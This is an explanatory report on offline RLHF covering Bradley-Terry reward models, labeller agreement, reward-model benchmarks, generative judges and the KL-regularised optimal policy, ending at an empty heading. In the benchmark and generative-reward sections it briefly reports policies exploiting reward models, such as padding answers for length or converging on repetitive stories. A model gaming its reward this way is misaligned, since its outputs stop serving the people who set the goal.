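# Offline RLHF: reward models from fixed preference data and fine-tuning with PPO and GRPO

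## What is offline RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers first fit a second network, the reward model, to a record of which responses people preferred, so that it can score responses nobody has judged. They then adjust the language model until its own responses score well. In offline RLHF, people give all their judgements before either stage begins. RLHF suits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, most readers can tell which of two summaries of a news story is better, but hardly anyone could write the rule as a formula.

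### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it gives a probability to each token that could come next. To generate a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a token that marks the end. If x is the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_T) is the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

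π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so "the policy" in RLHF means the language model being trained.

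Pretraining, the first phase of training, teaches a model to predict text. The resulting model continues a prompt without necessarily answering it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

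Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often from hired writers, and train the model to imitate those responses by predicting them token by token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct response.

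### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is a record that a judge preferred one response to another for the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. The comparison contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, so nobody can tell whether the judge valued the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

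In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

The reward model is a function r(x, y), learned from these choices, that gives a single score to any prompt x and response y. It usually starts as a copy of the supervised model. Developers replace the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other.

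### One prompt, one response, one score

In most reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation for the next one. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, switching the heater on now affects the temperature a minute later, so a good policy has to account for later effects. The usual goal is therefore to maximize the sum of rewards over many steps, often with later rewards discounted.

RLHF drops nearly all of this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which the policy receives a random customer prompt and produces a response, the reward model returns a score, and the episode ends. The next prompt does not depend on the last response. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. PPO does treat each token in the response as a time step, but the reward model scores only the finished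 text. Implementations normally apply no discount, so the score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the goal of this stage as maximising a "(regularized) average reward". The average is an expected value over prompts and responses:

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the distribution of prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

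The average reward here is the score of the policy's response, averaged over randomly chosen prompts and the responses the policy might give. Reinforcement learning textbooks also use "average reward" to mean the long-run reward per step in a task that never ends, which is the limit of (r_1 + … + r_T)/T as T grows. That criterion would suit a thermostat running for years, but RLHF doesn't use it because each episode ends after one response.

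The word "regularized" refers to a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt x,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π(· | x)

To estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, one samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

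KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Suppose only two responses are possible, π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved π to 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, while KL(π_ref‖π) is about 0.51.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's text close to what the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy. A weight, β, sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given divergence.

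### The pipeline in order

The numbers of prompts in this table come from InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI.

| Step | Data | What changes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to about 13,000 prompts | The language model | Nothing |
| Collecting comparisons | Model responses to about 33,000 prompts, with human rankings | Nothing | The models that supply the responses |
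| Reward modelling | The comparisons from the previous step | The reward model | The comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and fresh responses from the policy | The policy and, under PPO, a value network | The reward model and the reference policy |

The last step is a loop. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy, which then generates a new batch.

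Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs four large networks. It trains the policy and a value network, which predicts how much reward to expect, while the reward model and the reference policy stay frozen. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that holding all four at once takes a lot of processor memory, which is especially difficult for projects with modest hardware.

GRPO removes the value network and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) expands the initials as "group relative policy optimisation" and traces the method to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some papers, including *SharedRep-RLHF*, mistakenly expand the P as "preference", which is misleading because the algorithm doesn't require preferences and can work with any numerical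 score.

### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers use "offline" in two senses, and PPO is offline in one of them and online in the other.

In one usage, "offline" means that the human preference data is fixed before training. Dong and colleagues describe offline learning as learning in which the trainer cannot ask for more preferences once training has started. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise gives an offline algorithm that takes a pre-collected set of comparisons and never adds to it. The policy can still generate any amount of new text during training. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on the style of short passages, the policy trained for two million episodes, generating a response in each one for a reward model to score. In some offline runs, the reward model was trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, or one for every 400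 responses it scored.

In the other usage, "offline" means that the policy trains only on text collected beforehand. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) classes the original form of RLHF as online, because it trains on samples from the current policy. The paper uses "offline" for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a reward model or new text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction with the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy", and puts generation, which DPO does not need, at 60% of the compute used by PPO and GRPO.

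The rest of this report uses "offline RLHF" in the first sense, in which the comparisons are fixed but the policy keeps generating responses. In iterated RLHF, by contrast, people also judge the current policy's responses, and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments.

Real projects do not always fit one category. InstructGPT, the best-known example of the pipeline, was mostly offline. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of its comparisons involved responses from supervised models, but some involved responses from models already trained with PPO. Stiennon and colleagues call their own data collection "offline", meaning that the labelling happened in batches instead of continuously. But they alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to the labellers and retraining on everything gathered so far, which is iterated RLHF by the definition above.

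### From Atari games to chatbots

Learning from human ratings and rankings is older than these language models, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 such choices made in under an hour.

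That system was online, with new comparisons arriving while the agent trained. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be provided throughout training. Offline RLHF does not follow that advice, and much of the later research is about how much this hurts the results.

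Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 both with and without fresh comparisons. Judges had no clear preference between the two versions when the task was to continue a passage in a positive or descriptive style, but for summaries of Reddit posts they preferred the version trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. The style task asked for only 24 tokens of text and needed very little data, so it was probably the easier test for a fixed dataset.

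A year later, Stiennon and colleagues focused on summarization, using larger models and supervising the labellers more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a single task to the full range of prompts customers submitted, with about 40 contractors supplying the judgements. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later in 2022 and said it was trained with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

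By late 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer post-training process. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF, DPO and related methods) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last method replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and accounts for much of the recent growth in post-training compute. The two kinds of reward can also be combined. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

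The leading companies train their models in many rounds and publish few details, so outsiders cannot say how much of their preference data is fixed in advance. Dong and colleagues observed in 2024 that open-source projects were still largely confined to offline learning. They attributed this to the extremely high cost of collecting human feedback repeatedly, whereas anyone can download an existing dataset of comparisons and train on it.

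## How do fixed comparisons become a reward model?

A dataset of comparisons contains choices but no scores. To get scores, developers assume a formula for how likely a judge is to pick one response over another, given a score for each. They then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Almost all developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is a general tool for ranking things from paired comparisons, and its uses include taste tests and sports results (Butler, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*).

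### The Bradley-Terry loss

Suppose every response has some positive strength, and a judge picks a response with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths on offer. Writing each strength as exp(r) allows the score r to be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

P(y beats y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y)) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores:

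P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the gap is zero.

Training maximises the probability of all the recorded choices together. In practice, developers minimise the average negative logarithm of that probability, which comes to the same thing. If y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l the other one, the loss for a single comparison is

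loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(d)). Each training step therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, weighted by the probability the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice.

| Score gap in favour of the preferred response | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
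| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect on training. A pair scored in the wrong order by a margin of 1 has nearly three times the effect of a pair scored in the right order by the same margin. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but a mislabelled pair has just as much effect.

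*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In the simplest case, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Developers usually train the rest of the network at the same time.

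The features are essential because the comparisons are so sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The Arena had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in just one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N. A reward model instead learns what preferred responses have in common, which also lets it score responses nobody has compared. The paper proves that, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate.

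Sparse data also make overfitting easy. Butler studies cases in which the best-fitting probabilities reach 0 or 1, so no finite scores maximise the likelihood. This happens when two responses are compared once with each other and never with anything else, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. A large network can lower the loss in this way by memorising individual pairs.

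### Scores have no natural zero

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the predicted preference probabilities stay the same. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a dull answer to an easy one, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own.

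Developers therefore have to choose which reward level counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the output of InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' own example responses scored 0 on average. The constant shifts all rewards equally, so the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's still depends on how the network generalises.

The unit is less arbitrary, since a score gap of 1 always means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning. But the size of the gap depends on how consistently labellers choose as well as on the quality of the responses. If labellers become careless and choose more randomly, the fitted gaps shrink even though the responses are the same. This matters in fine-tuning, where β is the increase in score needed to offset one unit of divergence.

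### The InstructGPT recipe

Labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, rather than judging one pair at a time. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. The whole dataset therefore contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass because it had updated on each response up to eight times. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element and averaging their losses. The model then scores each response once, and all 36 pairs contribute to the same update. This took much less computation and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons.

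The reward model output a single number and had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. The smaller size saved computing power, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

One pass over the data became the usual practice because more passes risked overfitting. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) question whether one pass is always best, since eight of the 18 top reward models in their training experiments were trained for two.

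### How accurate can a reward model be?

A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the labeller chose. Labellers sometimes disagree with one another, which limits how high this accuracy can go. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is typical. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

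A reward model's accuracy might be able to exceed 72.6%, the rate at which labellers agree with each other. Two labellers can disagree because either of them departs from the majority view, but a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would be wrong only when the one labeller it was checked against disagreed with the majority.

Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and each labeller independently picks the majority's choice with probability p. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both miss it, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p = 0.84. A perfect reward model would then match a labeller's choice 84% of the time. Suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on about 45% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They again agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect reward model also gets only 72.6%, because it can't predict the coin tosses. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives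 a maximum accuracy between these two values, as long as labellers choose independently.

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. Because labellers disagree with one another, these accuracies could be close to the highest achievable or more than ten points below it. Finding out which is true would require several labellers' votes on each pair.

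Inconsistent labels damage the reward model less than these figures might suggest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and measured the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% with half the labels random, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them random. Random errors shrink the gap between two responses but leave the better one ahead on average. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, and a later section covers them.

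### When the assumptions fail

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions needed for the Bradley-Terry formula to describe human choices. Each response has one fixed utility, the same for everybody. A labeller perceives that utility with some personal error and picks whichever response seems better. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair, so the chance of picking the response with lower utility depends only on how far apart the utilities are. A single score per response also makes preferences transitive: if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.

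The first assumption fails when labellers want different things. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that averaging can create such cycles. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split on every pair, when the real split is 67 to 33. More data would not help, because with cyclic preferences the estimates settle on the closest approximation that has no cycles, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

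The assumption about noise can fail even if everyone agrees on what is good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from the fact that some differences are easier to see than others. An incoherent sentence is obvious, while a subtle factual error takes work to find. If labellers split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

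Xing gives an example in which a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is last. A's advantages are hard to spot, so it beats each of the others only 60% of the time. C's faults are obvious next to B, so B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but a fit with equal numbers of each comparison gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B scores highest because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

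How often this happens in real data is unclear. Xing looked for signs of it in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the voting patterns, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The votes therefore do depart from Bradley-Terry, but only slightly, and the departure may have other causes because the data pool many voters and many kinds of prompt. The test also can't detect problems that don't produce cycles. If labellers consistently favour a familiar format, for example, a Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, and the reward model will give that format higher scores.

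Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response won or lost, can serve as an alternative. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but fine-tuning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it balances higher scores against divergence from the reference policy.

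### Testing a reward model on benchmarks

Accuracy on held-back comparisons measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of one group of labellers. Researchers use shared benchmarks to compare reward models trained on different data. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, so random guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after fine-tuning.

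Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and more informative. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains include precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and "ties", where several answers are equally correct. Asked for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score red and green about the same, and both above any wrong answer. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. These are some of the scores from 2025, in per cent:

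| Model | Average | Safety | Maths | Ties | Factuality | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to judge | 79.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted to judge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 41.9 |

A specialised model with 8 billion parameters came out ahead of much larger general-purpose ones, though not in maths.

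Developers mostly want to know whether a reward model with a high benchmark score leads to a better policy. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

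The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. They also cite evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy.

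*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result for reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall, but a reward model with a higher score did not always produce a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model increased its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest model.

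### Generative reward models

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, distinguish reward models that output a number from generative reward models. A generative reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and one or more responses and writes a judgement, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can use an off-the-shelf model or train one on the recorded comparisons, treating the human choice as the right answer.

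A generative reward model that compares two responses directly does not have to fit its verdicts to one consistent scale, so it can express cycles. But PPO and GRPO need a number for each response. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes one way to get it. The responses to a prompt play a knockout tournament, with the frozen reward model deciding each match, and a response drops out after two losses. The reward depends on the final rank:

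reward = 1 − (rank − 1) / (K − 1)

With K = 5, the top-ranked response gets 1, the second 0.75 and the last 0. These values depend only on rank, so the top response gets 1 whether it wins by a little or a lot.

Another approach is to check each response against a list of criteria and add up the weights of those it meets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two reward models, ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested. But the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, although mostly by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because true-or-false verdicts often give several responses the same total, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

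A written judgement also lets researchers check the reasons for a choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models with almost identical benchmark scores. With RRM-32B as the reward model, the policy's quality collapsed during training, while with Qwen3-14B it kept improving. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on poor reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

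Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the tuned policy, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. The contrast probably overstates the stricter score's advantage, because it comes from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give sound reasons. On the benchmark they examined most closely, plain accuracy also varied only between 73% and 76%, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range.

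Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether reward models that reason before answering train better policies for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter "gold" model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the preferences. In place of human readers, the gold model then labelled the data for smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and rated the policies trained with them. Some of the smaller models reasoned before giving a verdict, and the others gave only the verdict.

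The reasoning models matched the gold model's choices more often than the answer-only models did at every size. But in seven of eight matched pairs, the policy trained with the answer-only model reached the higher peak rating. A reasoning model saved at 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a version saved later in the same training run at 82.3%. Size helped more reliably, at least among the answer-only models, where the largest, at 14 billion parameters, was the best for training a 4-billion-parameter policy.

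Reasoning itself may not explain the gap between the reasoning and answer-only reward models, because they were trained differently (GRPO for one, supervised fine-tuning for the other). The policies learned through a version of DPO that uses fresh responses, and PPO or GRPO might give a different result. The gold model was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared the answer-only models' biases. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, which is no better than chance. Highly rated policies could also produce repetitive writing. At the peak of one answer-only run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

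## What does the fine-tuning stage maximise?

Fine-tuning starts from a frozen reward model and looks for the policy with the highest regularised average reward. In full, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π(· | x)‖π_ref(· | x))]

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, so β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

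The divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit into a single reward for each response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Doubling a response's probability increases its penalty by β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. The penalty becomes a bonus when the policy gives a response less often than the reference policy does. The values of β in use are small. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02 for InstructGPT, while Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

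### The best possible policy

Suppose the policy could take any probabilities at all for each prompt, whatever network has to produce them. The best policy then has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

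Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c

where c is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, produces the optimal policy:

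π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. To get π*, we multiply each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescale so that they sum to 1. *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that the objective is strictly concave whenever β is positive, so it has only one optimum.

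Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the factors are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^2 = 7.39, which turn the probabilities into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats |
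|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy scores 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03 on the objective. A policy that always gave C would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, so it would score only 0.39. The reference policy scores 0.70 without any training. At β = 0.1 the same divergence lowers the score by only 0.16, and the optimal policy gives C almost all the probability.

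Training is still necessary despite the formula, because Z(x) sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it for real text. Even for the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^113 possibilities. To see how close PPO came to the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). They used a small model, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. After two million episodes the policy still earned clearly less than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at low divergences, because higher ones would have required too many samples.

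Direct preference methods start from the same formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves it for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z(x) then cancels, so the policy can learn directly from the comparisons.

### What the formula implies

Because π* multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, it never gives a response that the reference policy never gives, however high the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for tasks where a response either succeeds or fails, if the reference policy never succeeds, the optimum is the reference policy itself and the success rate stays at zero.

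Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the obstacle is that some responses are too rare to be sampled. The formula includes a response with a probability of one in a trillion, but that response would almost certainly not appear in InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes unless training first made similar responses common.

This barrier depends on the order of the arguments in the divergence. KL(π‖π_ref) becomes infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref excludes, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) stays finite. For example, moving half of the probability to excluded responses and scaling down the rest evenly gives a KL(π_ref‖π) of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Being able to move probability this way is of little use with fixed data. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026)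 explains that the data cannot show which excluded responses are good without some assumption linking their rewards to those of other responses.

The optimal policy also never reduces a response's probability to zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best policy is usually deterministic, and notes that the ratio between π* and π_ref is bounded. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, no probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β). In the example, where β = 1, that factor is 7.4. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward range of just 1 allows a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the bound is very weak.

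The reference policy still matters even with a factor that large. The probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities, so the probabilities of two responses under the reference policy can easily differ by a factor of more than e^50. If a garbled response scores 1 point higher than a fluent one but is e^200 times less likely under π_ref, it is still e^150 times less likely under π*.

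Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the reward model's scale is also known. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. Without rescaling, careless labelling would shrink the score gaps between responses, and the policy would move less at the same β.

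By contrast, the optimal policy does not depend on the level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. As Rafailov and colleagues show, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor, which cancels.

The penalty is also equivalent to a limit on divergence. In the example, no policy within 0.32 nats of the reference can have an average reward above 1.35. If one did, it would score higher than π* on the objective at β = 1, but π* maximises that objective. Each β corresponds to some divergence limit, and a developer can fix either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptive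 writing. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% at a time.

### Bayesian updating and pooled preferences

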